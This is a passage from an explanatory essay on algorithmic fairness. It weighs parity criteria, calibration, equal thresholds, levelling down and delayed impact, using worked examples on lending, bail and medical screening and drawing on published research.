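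This reply allows that parity in some statistic may be necessary for fairness but doesn't show that it is, and Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which statistic it would be. Hedden's second version is also a problem for them, because it uses ordinary data about many people and the gap between randomly assigned rooms still seems harmless. They could answer that proportionate harm matters between races but not between rooms. But then the argument would depend on what is special about race, not on how the algorithm estimates probabilities.

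Another reply is that fair predictions don't guarantee fair decisions. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, distinguishes predictions that contain systematic errors about one group from decisions that distribute a good unjustly. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a higher false positive rate for Black inmates seems unfair to them if the result is imprisonment, but not if it is access to helpful services. Hedden agrees that people can use a fair prediction unfairly, but replies that whether a gap harms a group depends on the use, so no single statistic is necessary in every use. This is compatible with the published guides, which match a statistic to each use, but not with treating one statistic as the definition of fairness everywhere.

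Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) go further than Beigang and argue that only the use of a model can be unfair. By contrast, Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, consider a model itself unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. By this standard, the coin algorithm is fair because nobody can predict room B's coins any better. But the 20-point gap in accuracy would be unfair if the people in room B were disadvantaged and their labels were vague only because nobody had bothered to measure their coins carefully.

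Benjamin Eva's criterion, base-rate tracking, is a rival to calibration that requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva considers it necessary for fairness and argues that a weak form of calibration isn't sufficient. Under the weak form, a given score must correspond to the same true rate in every group, but it needn't equal that rate. Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of people who score 0.5 reoffend and 20% of people who score 0.4 do. Half of the first group has each score, and everyone in the second group scores 0.4. The scores are weakly calibrated, but the base rates are 50% and 20% while the average scores are 0.45 and 0.40, so the groups look almost equally risky.

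Eva thinks it is unfair to treat groups as equally risky when they aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions this intuition with the example of airport screening, where scanning everyone's bags seems fair even though some passengers pose more risk than others.

The coin algorithm satisfies Eva's criterion, base-rate tracking, since the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that this criterion is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds except in trivial cases, so it doesn't help anyone who wants equal error rates.

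Even calibration may not be necessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) defends comparing error rates without requiring parity. A court has to decide how many needless detentions it will accept to avoid one dangerous release, and fairness requires it to weigh these errors the same way for Black and white defendants. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between the groups, the court may be weighing the errors differently. Hellman treats this difference as a sign of unfairness rather than unfairness itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates. The ratio can differ even when base rates are equal. In the coin example, room A has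 three false positives for every false negative and room B has one, although the algorithm uses the same threshold in both. In 2025, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King similarly treated a difference in this ratio as initial evidence that a decision maker doesn't care equally about the groups.

### One threshold, unequal error rates

Room A's error rates are lower because its coins are easier to call. Real groups can differ in a similar way, and in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) consider parity's sensitivity to such differences a basic flaw. They argue that fairness usually concerns people at the margin, close to the decision threshold. For example, the least risky person a court detains should be equally risky in every group. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, a problem known as infra-marginality.

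Suppose a court detains defendants whose risk of reoffending is above 25%. It might choose this threshold because it values preventing a crime at four times the cost of a detention. Detaining a defendant with risk *r* is worthwhile on average when *rb* > *c*, or *r* > *c*/*b*, where *b* is the benefit of preventing a crime and *c* is the cost of a detention. Here *c*/*b* is 1/4. Two groups, C and D, have 100 defendants each, and the court knows everyone's risk.

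| Risk of reoffending | Group C | Group D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 people | 80 people | Release |
| 30% | 20 people | 10 people | Detain |
| 60% | 20 people | 10 people | Detain |

In group C, 76 people would not reoffend, and the court detains 22 of them (14 from the 30% row and 8 from the 60% row). In group D, 83 people would not reoffend, and the court detains 11 of them. The false positive rate is 29% in group C and 13% in group D, even though the court treats people with the same risk identically.

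The court could equalize the rates by releasing 17 of the 20 people in group C with a 30% risk. It would then detain everyone in group D with that risk but only 3 of the 20 in group C.

The gap could also close in a way that harms group C. Suppose the police arrest another 100 of its members for minor drug offences, each with a 10% risk of reoffending, and the court releases them all. There are now 166 people in group C who would not reoffend, and the court still detains 22 of them, so the false positive rate falls to 13%, the same as in group D. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) used a similar example in an earlier version of the paper to argue that a group's false positive rate is a poor guide to its well-being.

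Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same pattern in health data from about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. They would then miss some Asian patients who need the test and screen some white patients who don't.

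They also proved that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the best threshold violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't show that the gaps will be large.

A higher false positive rate for a group doesn't mean that the model predicts worse for that group. In the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel predicted violent reoffending about equally well for Black defendants (AUROC 0.76) and white defendants (0.75), yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Hardt and colleagues hoped that their criteria would encourage developers to collect better data, but Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalize the rates by ignoring information about Black defendants. The rates became equal only once the AUROC for that group had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

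### Equal thresholds as a rival standard

Corbett-Davies and Goel instead propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, then applying the same threshold to everyone. If each type of error is equally harmful whoever is being judged, this gives each person the decision with the best expected result. Equalizing false positive rates on the COMPAS data would require thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, as its discussion makes clear.) If 25% is the right threshold, a court using the two unequal thresholds would detain white defendants who should go free and release Black defendants who pose a serious risk, often to their own communities.

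The standard can require the model to use sensitive attributes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that a race-blind model underestimates diabetes risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients, so a nominal threshold of 1.5% is in effect 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Similarly, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffend, compared with 65% of men with the same score. Applying one threshold to such scores therefore holds groups to different levels of risk, but using these attributes to correct the scores may be illegal or reduce public trust.

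The data may also misstate the risk, for example when biased policing inflates one group's arrest records. If a defendant's true risk is 20% but the model estimates 30%, a court that detains people above 25% will detain that defendant while releasing someone from another group whose 20% risk is estimated correctly. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem and see no easy solution. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crimes, which researchers believe are less affected by biased policing.

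Even when records are accurate, applying the same threshold to everyone can be unfair if the scores leave out relevant information. A bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants could score people only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated for both races. The bank could then apply one threshold to everyone and still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas.

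A harder objection is that the spread of risk may itself result from injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, David Grant argues that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Reliable borrowers from poor neighbourhoods can then be hard to tell apart from their neighbours, even when the bank uses everything in their records. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helps to explain differences in reoffending, but reply that this doesn't make the estimates wrong or mean that altering them would improve policy. Their reply answers the charge of inaccuracy, but not Grant's complaint, which is about who is harmed by weak evidence.

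The errors may also harm some people more than others. If high bail is a heavier burden on poorer defendants, the threshold for imposing it should arguably be higher for them. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for such exceptions to the equal-threshold rule, including in college admissions, where places are limited and a diverse class may benefit everyone. In these cases the rule requires moral judgments about harms and benefits, much as choosing a parity statistic does.

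### When a gap is evidence

Hardt and colleagues regard a violation of their criteria as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the gap would be if nothing were wrong. Even a fair threshold almost always produces some gap, so the existence of one is very weak evidence. But a large gap between large groups is rarely due to chance, as it could be between small groups. It usually means that group membership is connected to people's risk, to the data about them or to the decision rule, and an investigator can try to find out which.

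In the example with groups C and D, an investigator who knew only the false positive rates of 29% and 13% might suspect the court of bias. Comparing defendants with the same risk would show that the court applied one standard. If the court had detained people with a 10% risk in group C but released people with the same risk in group D, the comparison would have shown a double standard. The investigator would also have to check how the records measure reoffending, because a biased risk estimate can make unequal treatment look equal.

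A study's design can rule out the innocent explanation for an unequal statistic. In the hiring experiment described earlier, the younger and older applicants had comparable résumés, so the gap in callbacks is itself strong evidence of age discrimination.

A gap can also be unfair without any double standard if people are owed equality in the statistic itself. Someone who wants equal admission rates to make up for unequal schooling will object to a gap even if the university judges each applicant accurately. Hedden's example doesn't refute this view, because nobody in either room is owed a prediction of heads. But the view needs its own moral defence, because the size of a gap doesn't show that people are owed equality.

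## Whether an equal statistic shows fairness

Several earlier examples suggest that an equal statistic doesn't prove that a model is fair. A bank can equalise selection rates by lending to the members of group B who are least likely to repay. Biased labels can hide a gap, a developer can report whichever statistic happens to be equal, and Hardt and colleagues' two lending scenarios have the same statistics for different reasons. A natural response is to check more statistics.

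### How far a longer checklist helps

In May 2026, Smola and Smola proved that if two groups differ at all, satisfying any finite list of criteria leaves some other criterion violated. In their theorem, a criterion assigns each person a number, such as 1 if the model approves them and 0 if it doesn't, and requires both groups to have the same average.

Suppose a bank records only applicants' incomes, in tens of thousands of dollars, and their years in their current job. Group A averages 5 and 4, and group B averages 3 and 8, so the difference between the groups is the vector (2, −4). The bank's score is twice the income plus the years, which averages 14 in both groups. The gap is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−4) = 0 because the score's weights, (2, 1), form a vector at right angles to the difference. If the score were instead income minus twice the years, with weights (1, −2), the gap would be 1 × 2 + (−2)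 × (−4) = 10.

The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Let δ be the vector of differences between the groups, and let v₁ to vₘ be the directions of the *m* criteria. All the criteria are satisfied, so vᵢ · δ = 0 for each of them.
2. The groups differ, so δ isn't zero.
3. Use δ itself, scaled to length 1, as a new criterion. The gap it detects is the length of δ, which is greater than zero, so this criterion is violated.

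If only averages mattered, two checks would be enough, because groups with equal averages on both features also have equal averages on every weighted sum of them. But groups with equal averages can still differ. Everyone in one group might earn $50,000, while half of the other group earns $20,000 and half earns $80,000. Detecting this difference takes another criterion, such as the average of squared income. Smola and Smola use a kernel to represent each group's whole distribution as one vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, which no finite list of criteria can cover.

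Unlike the impossibility theorems, this result holds even when base rates are equal. It doesn't apply when the data can take only a few values. A yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no label have four combinations, so if two groups have equal base rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, their confusion matrices have the same proportions, though this doesn't determine which people are in each cell.

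Longer checklists help if the criteria are well chosen. Smola and Smola check directions in decreasing order of variance among people in the two groups combined. After *m* checks, the largest gap that can remain is 2√λ, where λ is the variance along the next direction. If the variance along the *j*th direction is proportional to 1/*j*², this limit is roughly proportional to 1/*m*, so doubling the number of checks about halves it, but it never reaches zero.

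On the Adult dataset, 10% of the squared difference between men and women remained after applying the best 12 criteria, or about 32% of the difference itself. Getting down to 10% took 2 criteria on COMPAS and 30 on Californian census data. A single criterion built from the measured difference between the groups worked better than the long lists, leaving less than 1% of the squared difference on Adult and about 4% on the census data.

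The conclusion that no checklist can certify fairness follows only if every difference a criterion can detect is unfair, which is hard to accept. The bank can't change its applicants' average income by changing its model. In Hedden's example, the two rooms contain different coins, so some criterion is violated even though nobody has treated either room unfairly. Smola and Smola note that whether a difference matters for a particular decision depends on the application. Their theorem shows that a finite checklist can't certify that two groups are alike. Someone who thinks fair lending requires only equal opportunity could still check it with one statistic. Arguing against that view requires examples of models that satisfy the statistic but still lead to unfair treatment.

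### Reaching parity by making a group worse off

In the loan example, the model approves 50 applicants in group A and 32 in group B. Suppose the bank wants equal selection rates and knows only each applicant's group and the model's original decision. It has two simple options:

- It can approve 18 more people in B. Only 4 of the 68 people rejected there are qualified, so about 1 of the 18 would repay and 17 would default. Accuracy falls from 80% to 72%.
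- It can reject 18 of the people it had approved in A, about 14 of whom would have repaid. Accuracy falls to 75%.

A method that looks for the most accurate model with equal selection rates will choose the second option. The violation falls from 0.22 to 0, but 18 people in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one.

Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that it is a normal result of how fairness methods work. Most parity criteria don't specify the value that the groups should share, so methods settle at the value that preserves the most accuracy. This usually means changing the decisions the model is least sure about, in both groups. In cancer screening, equalising true positive rates in this way could mean missing more cancers in the group that the model had served better, without finding any more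 in the other.

When the introductory example from Fairlearn's documentation was run on the Adult dataset with slightly more complex models, requiring parity in selection rates, true positive rates or true negative rates raised the chosen rate for the worse-off group and lowered it for the better-off one. Benchmarks that report only the gap between groups don't show these changes. A reader of ABCFair's tables, for instance, can't tell which group's rate moved.

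A loss for the better-off group isn't always levelling down. If the bank can make only 82 loans, it has to take some from A to give more to B. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that aren't needed to help anyone. They also accept that levelling down can serve a further purpose. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them. Both policies treated everyone equally, so equality alone can't explain why one seems much worse than the other.

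### Minimum standards and fairness without harm

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with a minimum rate for every group. With a minimum selection rate of 40%, the bank would have to approve eight more people in group B, and rejecting people in A wouldn't help it comply. On the Adult dataset, they raised women's selection rate to match men's without lowering men's, which reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. When they raised women's rate only as far as ordinary parity had, accuracy fell less than under ordinary parity, but a gap between women's and men's rates remained.

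Somebody still has to choose the minimum, and a higher rate doesn't always benefit the group. Of the eight extra borrowers in group B, seven or eight would probably default. If a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower and a default −1, as in an earlier example, approving these eight lowers B's average benefit from 0 to −0.07. A rule that maximizes the worst-off group's average benefit would not approve them.

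Another alternative is to require that mitigation harm no group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, published in February 2026, applies this to image classifiers. The baseline is a strong ordinary model, and a mitigated model meets the no-harm condition if its error is no higher than the baseline's in any group. Models that improve accuracy for the worse-off group but reduce it for the other rank lower, and those that reduce it for both rank lower still. In the loan example, cutting approvals in A would fail the condition, because accuracy there would fall from 80% to 69%.

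Many methods designed for fairness did not reliably beat a carefully tuned ordinary model. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, gave the most dependable improvement and often improved both fairness and accuracy. The training algorithm and learning rate also affected both. An earlier method may therefore have looked good partly because its developers compared it with a badly tuned baseline.

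The same problem can affect the no-harm condition, since a weak baseline is easy to match. The condition also preserves whatever advantage the better-off group already has. Because it applies to group averages, a method can satisfy it while making many individuals worse off.

### Who is selected within each group

Suppose two methods each cut group A's approvals from 50 to 32, keeping 28 qualified and 4 unqualified applicants. All the statistics in the earlier tables would be identical, yet the two approval lists could have only 16 people in common.

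*Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) examines how seven mitigation methods change the order in which a model ranks people within a group. The experiments used neural networks and five datasets, with each method at its default settings. These are some of the results on the Adult dataset.

| Method | Gap in selection rates | Share of people selected | AUROC among women | AUROC among men |
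|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 26 points | 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 9 points | 16.1% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.5 points | 16.7% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.5 points | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The last two methods had the same gap, but one selected about 33 times as many people as the other. Learning Fair Representations also ranked people within each sex almost at random, and it was far from parity by a relative measure. About a third of the people in Adult are women, so the figures imply that it selected men at several times the rate of women.

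Adversarial debiasing ranked both sexes slightly more accurately than the original model, but it reversed the order of about 10% of pairs of people of the same sex. Setting a separate threshold for each sex doesn't change that order. Another post-processing method equalises error rates by changing randomly chosen decisions, so it can reject one person while approving another in the same group with a lower score.

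Changing the order of people within a group can be justified if the original order was biased. Suppose that discrimination has lowered every woman's score to 90% of what it should be. The order among women is still right, and a bank with a threshold of 0.5 can correct the bias exactly by using 0.45 for women. If it has lowered only mothers' scores, the order is wrong, and no single threshold for women can fix it. Goethals and colleagues prove that when there is no bias within groups, the best fair decisions always come from using a separate threshold for each group. Many of the methods they tested change the order anyway, without assuming or looking for such bias. They acknowledge that a user who can't legally set separate thresholds may have to accept some reordering.

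They also recommend comparing methods by how well their scores rank people within each group, then setting thresholds to fit the number of places available. A benchmark that did this wouldn't reward a method for reaching parity by rejecting nearly everyone.

### What happens after the decision

Parity describes decisions at one moment, but a decision can help or harm a group later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this for lending. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises by *c*₊ if the borrower repays and changes by *c*₋, a negative number, after a default. For someone whose chance of repaying is ρ, the expected change from getting a loan is

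Δ = *c*₊ρ + *c*₋(1 − ρ).

People who are refused a loan keep their score. The effect on a group is the sum of Δ over everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 50. A disadvantaged group of 100 includes 20 people with a 90% chance of repaying, 20 with a 60% chance and 60 with a 10% chance. A loan changes their expected scores by +40, +10 and −40 points respectively. The bank loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so without a fairness constraint it lends only to people with more than a 75% chance of repaying, who make up 20% of the group. Demographic parity could require it to lend to a larger share of the group, depending on the share of the other group that gets loans.

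| Selection rate in the disadvantaged group | Average change in credit score |
|---|---|
| 20% (no constraint) | +8 |
| 40% | +10 |
| 50% | +6 |
| 65% | 0 |
| 80% | −6 |

At 40%, parity helps the group. At 50%, the group still gains, but less than it would have without the constraint. At 65%, its average score doesn't change, and at 80%, it falls.

Liu and colleagues proved that both demographic parity (equal selection rates) and equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) can raise, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average credit score, while under a mild assumption a bank that only maximises profit never lowers it. In some cases equal selection rates lower the average but equal true positive rates don't. For example, if a bank approves 80% of the other group, including five-sixths of those who would repay, matching that selection rate lowers the disadvantaged group's average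 by 6 points. To match the true positive rate instead, the bank needs to approve 30 of the disadvantaged group's 36 expected repayers. It can do this by lending to the group's 40 safest applicants, which raises the average by 10 points.

Parity does better if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. Suppose the 60 people who appear to have a 10% chance of repaying actually have a 60% chance. Each loan to them then adds 10 points on average, and the group gains at every selection rate in the table. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of error narrows the range of cases in which parity causes a decline. Their experiments with US credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

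Liu and colleagues also suggest choosing the policy that raises the group's scores most, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In this example, the bank would lend to the 40 safest applicants if the limit were loose enough. But this requires knowing how loans affect people, and a user who knows this no longer needs parity as a substitute. The model covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues expect that over longer periods, changes in the wider economy could matter more than the bank's policy. The model also treats a refusal as harmless, which would be wrong for someone who needed the loan to keep a business open.

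### The system around the model

A model's output is often only one step in a decision. Suppose a model recommends 40 of 100 loan applicants in each of two groups, and loan officers then approve 38 of those recommended in group A and 30 of those in group B. The recommendations satisfy demographic parity, but the final approvals don't. Unfairness can also arise before anyone applies. Liu and colleagues give the example of 1980s computer advertisements, which targeted men and may have contributed to the gender gap in computing. Even if a model later treated male and female applicants for computing jobs equally, its output statistics would leave out the women who never applied.

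Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, identify eight limits, including the need for sensitive data and the difficulty of reusing a solution in a new setting. Another is that developers can check only for biases they have thought of. They quote a technology worker from an earlier study who said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

Parity also can't show whether anyone should use a system at all. Os Keyes and colleagues made this point in a satirical 2019 paper about improving an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into nutritious slurry. Selecting men and women at equal rates would not make that system acceptable. Buyl and De Bie cite doubts about whether predictive policing can ever be ethical, given its long history of biased practices. Even if error rates were equal across groups, residents could object to heavier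 policing based on a prediction.

### The case for a partial check

Critics of parity generally don't want users to stop measuring it. Mittelstadt and colleagues think the standard measures give a helpful warning that a model may be harming groups in different ways, and object mainly to using them to decide which model to deploy. Buyl and De Bie think technical tools can remain valuable if people are clear about how little of the problem the tools cover.

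Smola and Smola's mathematics also supports a limited use of parity, because passing a finite set of checks guarantees whatever follows from them. For example, a bank that scored applicants only by weighted sums of income and years in a job would need just two checks, one for each quantity.

How useful a fairness check is depends on how the user reports it. If a bank says only that its model is fair, readers can't tell what the bank tested. The bank could instead report that the model approved 40% of both men and women among last year's applicants, compared with 50% of men and 40% of women before mitigation. Readers could then see that the gap closed only because the model approved fewer men.
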